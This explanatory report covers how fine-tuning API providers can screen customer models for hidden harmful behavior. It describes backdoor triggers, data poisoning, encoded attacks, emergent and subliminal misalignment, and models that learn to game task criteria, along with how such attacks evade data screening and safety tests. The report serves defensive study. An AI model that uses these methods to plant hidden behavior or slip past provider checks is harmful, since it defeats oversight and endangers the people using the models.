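# How fine-tuning API providers can screen customer models for hidden harmful behavior

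## How does a fine-tuning service work, and what can its provider see?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. A law firm might want a model to draft in the firm's style, or a software company might want one to always answer in a fixed data format. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service over an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the company's computers. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a version of its model on them, and the customer then sends requests to the new model just as they would to the old one.

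AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Sometimes the change is obvious because the fine-tuned model answers any request. In other cases the model passes the usual safety tests and misbehaves only when its input contains a *trigger*, which is a particular word, format or topic. *Hidden harmful behavior* is harmful behavior that fine-tuning introduces and ordinary safety tests do not detect. A provider's chances of finding it before the model goes into use depend first on what the provider can see, which on most services is nearly everything except the customer's intentions.

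### One job from start to finish

A *fine-tuning job* is one customer request to train a model on one dataset. On OpenAI's service, the request comes from an account that belongs to an organization, and OpenAI records the organization's ID with each job. The provider therefore knows which account ordered which model, though it may know much less about the people behind the account. Microsoft Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building applications on AI models. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, an ordinary user on the customer's staff can train a model there, but only someone with an owner's role can deploy it.

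The customer then uploads a text file with one example per line, typically a prompt and the reply the model should learn to give. OpenAI accepts files with as few as 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands and caps each file at 512 MB. The provider therefore has the complete dataset before training begins. It can read every line, but it may not be able to tell what the examples are meant to do.

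To start the job, the customer names the file, a training method and a *base model*, meaning the provider's model before the customer's fine-tuning. The customer can also adjust a few settings, such as the number of *epochs* (full passes through the data) and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model). Both companies let customers start from a model that they have already fine-tuned. A provider that looks for changes by comparing the new model with its starting point will then miss anything an earlier job introduced, unless it compares the new model with the base model instead.

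Training takes minutes or hours. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample record of a finished job that took about 15 minutes. The job made 10 passes over a tiny file, for a total of 1,700 training tokens (word fragments). An hour-long safety check would make that customer's total wait about five times as long. The record also lists the settings and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Microsoft says that using the same seed and settings should produce the same result except in rare cases, so a provider suspicious of a model could train it again, perhaps leaving out part of the data to see what changes.

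At the end of each epoch, the service saves a *checkpoint*, a complete working copy of the model at that stage. OpenAI keeps the last three and lets the customer use any of them. Microsoft does much the same, and its customers can also pause a job and, once Microsoft's safety evaluations have finished, deploy the model as it stands. One job can therefore produce several usable models, and a provider that tests only the final one leaves the others unexamined.

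When training ends, an OpenAI customer receives a model ID and can start sending requests immediately. On Foundry, deployment is a separate step, which the customer can do manually or set to happen automatically. The provider is best placed to investigate between the end of training and the first request, however short that interval is, because it then has the dataset, the base model and the fine-tuned model. It can ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. It also has the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does, so it can study the model's internal computation as well as its answers.

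After deployment, the provider also sees the model's traffic, because every request and reply passes through its machines. OpenAI stores replies from its Responses API, one of the two interfaces for using a fine-tuned model, for 30 days by default. Traffic can show the model being used for harm, which no earlier material can, but the harm may already have happened by then. Clearing a model once doesn't permanently settle whether it is safe, because the model can outlast its deployment. Microsoft deletes a deployment that has been idle for more than 15 days but keeps the model, and the customer can deploy it again at any time.

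### Three training methods, and the adapter

The job just described used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which each example contains the reply to imitate. In *preference fine-tuning*, the customer supplies two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. OpenAI recommends it for tone and style. A legitimate preference file can contain offensive text, because a customer who wants a politer model has to include rude replies as examples to avoid. A filter that ignores which reply the customer preferred will misclassify the file.

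In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model writes its own answers to the customer's prompts instead of learning from example answers. A *grader* specified by the customer scores these answers, and training strengthens the reasoning behind those with high scores. Much of what the model learns therefore depends on the grader, and someone who read only the prompts could miss a grader that rewards the wrong behavior. Microsoft lists this method as available in Foundry for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and, by invitation, for GPT-5.

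Many services train only a small addition to the model, whatever the training method. Microsoft does this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and so does Tinker, a service from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

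The added weights form a *LoRA adapter*. Adapters appeal to customers because they lower costs, and in October 2026 Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* announced a preview that runs several adapters on the same hardware. Adapters also help a provider worried about hidden behavior, because everything the job taught the model is stored in one small set of numbers that the provider can remove, put back or examine separately.

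### Who controls what

A *threat model* describes what an attacker can do and what the defender can use to stop them. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gives one that fits most fine-tuning services. A provider offers a model M that has already had safety training. The attacker uploads a dataset D, receives a fine-tuned model M_D, and then sends it requests, hoping to get harmful help. The attacker chooses the data (or, in reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader) but cannot edit the weights or the training code. The defender has access to D, M and M_D and tries to detect the harmful job before deployment, without disrupting legitimate customers. Egler and colleagues also assume that M itself is harmless, which makes the task easier because the defender only has to find out what the job changed.

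On some services the customer now controls more than that. Tinker's customers write the training procedure as a short program, and Thinking Machines runs it across many processors. Microsoft put a similar product, Programmed Training, into public preview in November 2026. Its customers write the training loop and Foundry runs the hardware, according to *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026). The provider still carries out the computation and can test the finished model, but reviewing the data beforehand is less useful when the customer's code determines which examples to use, in what order and toward what goal.

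The attacker in this threat model is a customer, and that is only one of the ways a harmful model can come about.

A malicious customer knows what the hidden behavior is and how to trigger it. They can choose data that looks harmless and change tactics after a rejection. Identity checks and account bans have some effect in this case because the account holder is responsible.

An honest customer may also upload data that somebody else has poisoned. For example, an outsider could plant material in the public web pages or purchased datasets that a company uses for its training examples. This customer would pass any identity check and would want to know about the problem. The person who knows the trigger has no account with the provider and needs only some way to reach the customer's finished product. Egler and colleagues did not test this case, so their detection figures may not apply to it.

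Training for a legitimate purpose can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A *benign fine-tune* is a model fine-tuned for a legitimate purpose, even if the training weakened its safeguards. Egler and colleagues attribute some of their false alarms to real weaknesses that their system detected in benign models. Those alarms are mistakes if the purpose of screening is to catch bad customers, but they are useful to a provider that mainly wants to keep unsafe models out of use. Such a provider would presumably warn the customer instead of closing the account.

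### How to score a check

Suppose that a check gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10, and that a provider tries it on nine jobs whose true nature it already knows. The four harmful jobs score 9, 8, 6 and 3. The five benign jobs score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The provider has to choose a *threshold*, the score at or above which it flags a job. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful fine-tunes that the check flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of benign fine-tunes that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both:

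| Threshold | Harmful jobs flagged | Detection rate | Benign jobs flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Researchers often summarize such a table with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Four harmful and five benign jobs make 20 pairs. The harmful jobs that scored 9 and 8 rank above all five benign jobs, the one that scored 6 ranks above four, and the one that scored 3 ranks above three. The harmful job therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would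 give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect check would give 1.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold a provider would use. Most customers are presumably honest, so a provider can tolerate very few false positives, but AUROC also counts performance at thresholds far too low to be practical. Egler and colleagues tested an *auditing agent*, an AI model with tools that investigates another model and reports a risk score. When the agent could only read the training data, its AUROC was 0.849, and it detected 23.1% of the harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. With a full set of tools, its AUROC fell to 0.811, but it detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at the same false positive rate.

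That 56.2% detection rate also comes from a small sample. For each set of tools, Egler and colleagues ran 160 audits of harmful models and 100 audits of benign ones (20 on each of five models), so a false positive rate of 1% means one flagged benign audit. When they allowed no false positives, the fully equipped agent's detection rate dropped to 6.2% because of a single high score for a benign model. A provider with thousands of customers would need a far larger benign sample before it could trust a threshold chosen this way.

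### The market in December 2026

OpenAI extended self-serve fine-tuning to its GPT-3.5 Turbo model in August 2023, and thousands of organizations have since trained hundreds of thousands of models. The company is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, it stopped accepting jobs on May 7, 2026 from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

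A fine-tuned model runs only as long as its base model does. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models on the last possible day will have about eight days to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

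OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster than training, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." OpenAI gave no safety reason in the quoted text.

Microsoft, by contrast, has extended fine-tuning for some of the same models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February 2026 post by a Microsoft employee, reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June, existing customers can keep training GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027.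 Training for new customers was to end in October 2026, when the base models retire.

| Service | What customers can tune | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions; active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini for existing customers; GPT-5 by invitation; Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b | Microsoft, May 2026, and Microsoft, June 2026 |
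| Google Vertex AI | Gemini models | Sawers, May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude models | Sawers, May 2026 |
| Tinker | Open-weight models, among them Kimi K2 and two Qwen3-VL models | SiliconANGLE, December 2025 |

These companies differ in whose models they tune. OpenAI and Google tune their own. Amazon tunes another developer's model, as Microsoft does with the GPT models, so the company serving the customer did not design the refusals that fine-tuning may weaken. Thinking Machines and other hosts tune *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft also tunes open-weight models, and the two kinds of business began to merge in June, when Microsoft (2026) named Tinker as Foundry's way of changing a model's weights.

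Egler and colleagues trained all their test models through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI's withdrawal affects the evidence as well as the market. Their method needs the dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning, which the remaining hosts also have. But a company that hosts open-weight models has less to gain from using the method, because a customer it turns away can download the same base model and train it elsewhere.

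## What harmful behavior can a fine-tuned model hide?

The usual safety test for a language model is to send it a list of openly harmful requests and count how often it complies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) introduced one such list, with 330 requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. Egler and colleagues later used it on their own test models. A model that does well on this test can still be dangerous, because the test includes only plain requests sent under ordinary conditions.

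The table groups the published cases by the evidence a provider could find. One dataset can fit more than one row.

| Case | In the training data | In a standard test | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful data | Harmful requests with harmful answers | The model complies | Harmful replies in plain text |
| Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals | Harmless replies, often under an odd, repeated instruction | May look safe unless the tester adds that instruction | Harmful replies in plain text |
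| A few bad examples among many good ones | Bad lines that a small sample can miss | Depends on what the bad lines teach | Depends on what the bad lines teach |
| Encoded attack: the model learns to take harmful requests and answer them in a disguised form | Scrambled text, or text that passes for ordinary English | Refuses plain requests | Disguised requests and replies |
| Behavior behind a trigger | Bad examples with a feature that the good ones lack | Close to normal | Normal until the trigger appears |
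| Emergent misalignment: narrow bad training that spreads to general behavior | Flawed code or bad advice on one subject | Usually refuses; open-ended questions can expose it | Some malicious answers to innocent questions |
| Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data | Number lists, code or reasoning with no visible link to the trait | Open-ended questions can expose it if they resemble the training prompts | Some malicious answers to innocent questions |
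| Accidental loss of safeguards | Ordinary work data | Complies more often than before | Harmful replies if a user asks for them |

### Weakened refusals

By October 2023, Qi and colleagues had used OpenAI's public API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. GPT-4 gave the worst possible score to 1.8% of the original model's answers to the test prompts and to 88.8% of the fine-tuned model's. Training on 100 examples raised the rate to 91.8%. OpenAI's screening of training files let all 100 examples through, although GPT-4 rated every one as harmful as its scale allowed. Still, a provider that ran standard safety tests on the fine-tuned model would have caught it immediately.

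The same team then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples that contained nothing toxic but stressed obedience to the user. Neither GPT-4 nor any of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples. After 10 passes over the data, the rate of worst-scoring answers rose from 0% to 87.3%. They measured both rates with the *system prompt* (a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation) from the training examples. The original model resisted that instruction, so the training caused the increase. But a provider that tests without the instruction may see a much safer model. Egler and colleagues found this with several of the attacks they rebuilt. The resulting models looked relatively safe on the plain list and gave harmful answers only under *attack-specific testing*, meaning tests under the conditions that the training data suggests.

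Ordinary data can weaken refusals too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and the share of worst-scoring answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. They suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful conflicts with refusing. On the open-weight model Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly, and with 1,000 of them the GPT-3.5 Turbo rate was still 22.1%.

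A model can refuse fewer harmful requests without becoming useful for harm. One of the benign models that Egler and colleagues tested had learned Kashmiri, a language with little available training data. It sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, but its answers were not very coherent or helpful.

### A few bad examples, and triggers

A few bad examples can plant a hidden behavior even in a model fine-tuned on a large, mostly harmless dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. They raised the amount of harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and found that the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share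 of the dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API.

Poisoned documents can also plant a hidden behavior during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. In one study, 250 of them were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

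A provider that samples training files can't assume a file is safe because only a low percentage of its lines are bad. Suppose that 100 bad lines are enough for some attack. A reviewer who reads 500 random lines of a 10,000-line file has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad line. In a 100,000-line file with the same 100 bad lines, the chance falls to about 39%, though the attack may work just as well.

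Triggers can also hide harmful behavior from the standard test, whose requests don't contain them. When Qi and colleagues put harmful behavior behind a trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model gave worst-scoring answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it. The original model's rate was 1.8%, so without the trigger the fine-tuned model gave about 14 such answers out of 330, compared with 6 for the original. The rate for the Alpaca model, which was fine-tuned without harmful intent, was 31.8%, so a provider that ranked the two fine-tuned models by this test would stop the honest customer instead of the malicious one.

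Guessing at the trigger may not help much either. Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when the input contained a string that only looked similar to the trigger. The training file is a better place to look, because the bad examples in it have to contain the trigger.

### Encoded attacks

In 2024 researchers showed that fine-tuning could teach GPT-4 to read encoded harmful requests and reply in the same code. The model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Each training example looked harmless on its own, and the attack evaded dataset inspection, safety tests, and classifiers applied to the model's inputs and outputs.

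Egler and colleagues rebuilt two versions, one using visibly scrambled text and the other using text that resembled verse. In their published example from the scrambled version, the original model replied that an encoded request seemed garbled, while the fine-tuned model answered it. Providers can look for this difference. Scrambled text in a training file doesn't prove that a customer is hiding harmful behavior, since they might have a legitimate reason for an unusual format. It is much stronger evidence if the model refuses a request in English but fulfills the same request in code.

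Some covert attacks need no visible code. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built attacks entirely from harmless replies of the kind the original model already gives. Sample-by-sample screening, which judges each training example or reply alone, therefore finds nothing suspicious.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, even when users don't ask for harm. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers first reported it in February 2025, and the fullest account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more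 than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of innocent questions unrelated to code, advising violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they would tend to pass the standard list. Models trained simply to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but didn't behave maliciously in other contexts. To catch both faults, a provider needs to test models on other questions as well as harmful requests.

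The cause seems to lie partly in what the training examples imply about the assistant. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a stated reason, such as teaching, the same code didn't produce the broad effect. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found another part of the explanation: a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misbehavior is the more stable and efficient solution. Bad medical or financial advice in the training data can also cause the effect. Experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict it, and an honest customer could hardly be expected to foresee it either.

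### When good data hides the bad

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported an apparently cheap remedy: further training on a small amount of good data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment. Some later results are less comforting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. On the usual open-ended questions the models looked almost clean, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The team then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer like code. These are the shares of malicious answers:

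| Model | Usual questions, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

They call this *conditional misalignment*. Any context that resembles the harmful part of the training data may trigger it, even if nobody chose a trigger. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no malicious answers to general questions, but when the team reworded a question about boredom to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were malicious. The model's score on a standard test of truthfulness didn't drop, so that test would not have detected the problem.

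The evidence that good data hides harmful behavior is weaker when the good data comes after the bad. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models already trained on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 good examples. Malicious answers in the code format fell to 0.41%, which was about ten times the rate on ordinary questions but still very low. Later training on good data removed most of the problem here, rather than mainly hiding it as mixing good and bad data did.

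Telling a model during training that bad behavior is acceptable can also hide the behavior. In one test, researchers used a dataset that makes GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Hitler, and added a system prompt that made an unexpected persona seem requested. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the training prompt, they did so nearly every time, and some also did so under prompts with the opposite meaning. A tester who tries only prompts similar in meaning to the training prompt could miss such cases.

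Some of the alarms that Egler and colleagues counted as false in their screening tests may have been right, depending on the base model. They treated a model trained on the teaching version of the insecure code as benign because earlier tests had found no broad misalignment from that data. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on it gave malicious answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar classroom framing. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

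### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal learning* leaves even less visible evidence in the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the new model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the control models. When they trained on the misaligned model's solutions to school math problems instead, the rate was about 8%, although they had filtered out wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

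The trait passes only between models that share a starting point, or nearly so. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o can pass traits to each other, probably because they began from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Its core argument starts with a teacher whose weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. The student takes a small step from those same starting weights to imitate the teacher's outputs on some inputs. If J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, then for squared error the student's step is proportional to JᵀJd. The inner product of this step with d is proportional to ‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs.

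Reading the data doesn't reveal the trait, even to a model. GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up the trait when the team put the number lists in its prompt instead of training it on them.

Researchers still disagree about how reliable the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in small open-weight models it depended heavily on the size of the LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One model that had learned to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. That makes subliminal learning a poor tool for an attacker, but providers are still at risk, because Microsoft and Tinker both train LoRA adapters and a trait that appears only in the training context is easy to miss.

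An attacker would also need a misaligned model that matches the provider's, which is one reason Egler and colleagues consider this attack less likely than the others. An accident seems more plausible. A company might fine-tune a model, fail to notice that it has become misaligned, and use its outputs as training data for the next fine-tuning job on the same base model.

### Good data that strengthens a backdoor

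Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned data can teach a model a hidden behavior that the poisoned data alone does not. They instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts that contained a particular name. A copy trained only on these poisoned lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Extra training time doesn't explain the difference, because a copy trained equally long on the poisoned lists alone still didn't learn the behavior.

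Their explanation concerns what the training data leaves ambiguous. In the poisoned examples the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model could link German to either one. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the weights, so that is what happens, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. A simple regression model gives the share L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

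L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists a link to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. The team chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the near match with the measured 72.0% isn't independent support for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why a second small model, Gemma-3-4b, could learn the behavior from enough poisoned examples with no clean data.

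The effect extends beyond harmless traits like speaking German to misaligned behavior. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks under a system prompt that invited it to. Under that prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of questions before training, 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mix of 20% poisoned and 80% clean examples.

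This matters to a provider that investigates a suspicious job by retraining on part of its data. A model trained only on the suspicious lines could show no harmful behavior, and the provider might wrongly approve the whole file. Honest customers are also at risk, because a company that buys poisoned examples from one supplier may well combine them with good examples of the same task from elsewhere.

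Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, which seems to conflict with this. But their fine-tuning sets always paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were refused. The contrast that Clarke and colleagues consider essential was therefore present from the start, and the additional data was general-purpose.

### Deployed services and small models

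Much of this evidence comes from models that paying customers could fine-tune. Qi, Dubiński, Egler and their colleagues used OpenAI's API, as did Souly's team for its GPT-3.5 Turbo runs. The main results on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning also involve OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Nief's and Clarke's teams used open-weight models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, though Clarke's also used a small image classifier. Clarke's team hasn't tested full fine-tuning of larger models, so its result suggests a risk to commercial services but doesn't yet demonstrate an attack on one.

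All these cases are experiments in which researchers tried to produce a particular effect or to find out whether training would produce it. Egler and colleagues, for instance, confirmed that each attack worked before including it. The success rates describe what a capable customer could do on such a service. They don't measure how many customers have tried, and none of the cases is a documented instance of real-world abuse.

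## What do providers check today?

OpenAI and Microsoft check a customer's training data and test the finished model before the customer can use it. Amazon documents one automated check, which enforces another company's rules. Google's tuning guides and Thinking Machines' usage policy describe no safety check of data or models. Outsiders know about these checks from the companies' help pages and from error messages that customers have posted, so a company may run checks that it doesn't describe.

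| Service | Check of the training data | Check of the finished model | What the customer learns after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, but its fine-tuning guide doesn't explain it | 13 categories, each with a pass threshold | The categories that failed; little or nothing about a rejected file |
| Microsoft Foundry, GPT models | Four harm categories | A simulated conversation, same four categories | The categories that failed, sometimes with a count |
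| Amazon Bedrock | Automated tests against Anthropic's terms | None described | That the job may conflict with those terms |
| Google | None described | Optional quality tests that the customer sets up | Not applicable |
| Tinker | None described, only rules of use | None described, only rules of use | Not applicable |

### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each model after fine-tuning in 13 safety categories. Eight cover hate, threats, sexual content, self-harm and violence. The other five are help with illegal acts, propaganda, advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and two levels of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model from deployment if it misses the threshold in any category.

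OpenAI doesn't publish the test, but its error messages give some idea of it. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers quote errors from an evaluation called "refusals_v3", which broke down while running on categories such as hate. The name suggests that OpenAI sends the model requests it ought to refuse, one category at a time, and counts how often the model complies. If so, the test is much like the one researchers run with lists of openly harmful requests.

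Another customer posted a job log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI's system saved one checkpoint halfway through training and one at the end, created the fine-tuned model, and then began checking it against the usage policies. An internal error interrupted the evaluation. The system tried again after 11 minutes and once more 30 minutes later, then marked the job as failed. In this case, OpenAI didn't let the model through when the test couldn't finish. The log doesn't show whether the halfway checkpoint, which a customer can also use, would have gone through the same test.

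When a model fails, a message in the job's record lists the categories that missed their thresholds. The results also appear in the job's "moderation checks" section. Software can retrieve them from the job's list of events, under the type `moderation_checks`, which gives the result for each category and any enforcement. OpenAI suggests that customers use this information to decide which categories to target in retraining, and that they look for ideas about what training data to add in its Model Spec, a public document of rules and examples for model behavior.

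That advice makes sense for an honest customer whose model has lost some of its refusals. But Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with mixed datasets showed that good examples can hide misbehavior instead of removing it. If a customer adds safety examples until the model passes, the provider can't tell from the same test whether the misbehavior is gone or the test just no longer detects it.

OpenAI's guide doesn't mention screening training files, but customers in another forum thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, report that OpenAI rejected their jobs on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini because of an "unsafe training file" and didn't explain what made the file unsafe. OpenAI evidently blocks some files now, whereas in 2023 it accepted the openly harmful ones that Qi and colleagues submitted. It has published no figures on how many harmful files it catches.

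The result of the model test can also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one customer wrote that a dataset had earlier produced a model that passed, but now produced one that failed with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. A pass therefore applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test, and OpenAI's guide doesn't describe retesting older models when the system changes.

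OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations. It scheduled its tool for this, the Evals platform, to shut down on November 30, 2026, and now directs users to a separate product called Promptfoo. The 13-category test is the most detailed check these companies document, but once OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning, there will be no new self-serve jobs to test.

### Microsoft

Microsoft checks both the data and the model for the same four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. The fullest description is an older edition of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 were the most advanced models its customers could tune. By October 2025 Microsoft also offered GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (*The Developer’s Guide to Smarter Fine-tuning*, 2025). The safety page was still listed in April 2026 in Open Skill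 Index's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, a third-party index of Microsoft's documentation. According to Foundry's more recent guide, customers must also wait for safety evaluations before they deploy the model from a paused job. So some check still runs, though its details may have changed.

Microsoft's system checks the data before training. If it finds content above a set severity in any category, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. One such message, quoted by a customer in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), also gave a count of 70 for violence and had a space for the line numbers of samples. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) The message concerned the validation file, a separate set of examples for measuring progress during training, so Microsoft evidently checks that too. Ayala's organization had permission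 to change the content filters on its deployed models, but this didn't affect the training check, whose thresholds Microsoft sets and customers can't change.

Detailed messages help honest customers repair their data, but they also show a malicious customer which lines to reword. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, so trying again takes time but little money. A provider could reduce this problem by treating a series of rejected files from one account as a warning sign.

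After training, Microsoft's system simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often the replies contain harmful content. If the rate in any category is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and receives a message that names the category and advises them to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft records only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", so someone investigating the model later couldn't tell from the record how close it had come to failing.

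Microsoft says its fine-tuning check uses the same method as the checks on its base models, and the method draws on Azure's standard safety metrics. Microsoft also says that in its general safety evaluations, one fine-tuned GPT-4o model directs attacks on the system under test and a second GPT-4o model rates the risk in the results from very low to high. If the fine-tuning check works the same way, it is harder to pass than a list of blunt questions, because the attacking model can approach a subject indirectly. But if the attacking model hasn't seen the customer's training data, nothing in particular would lead it to try the customer's trigger.

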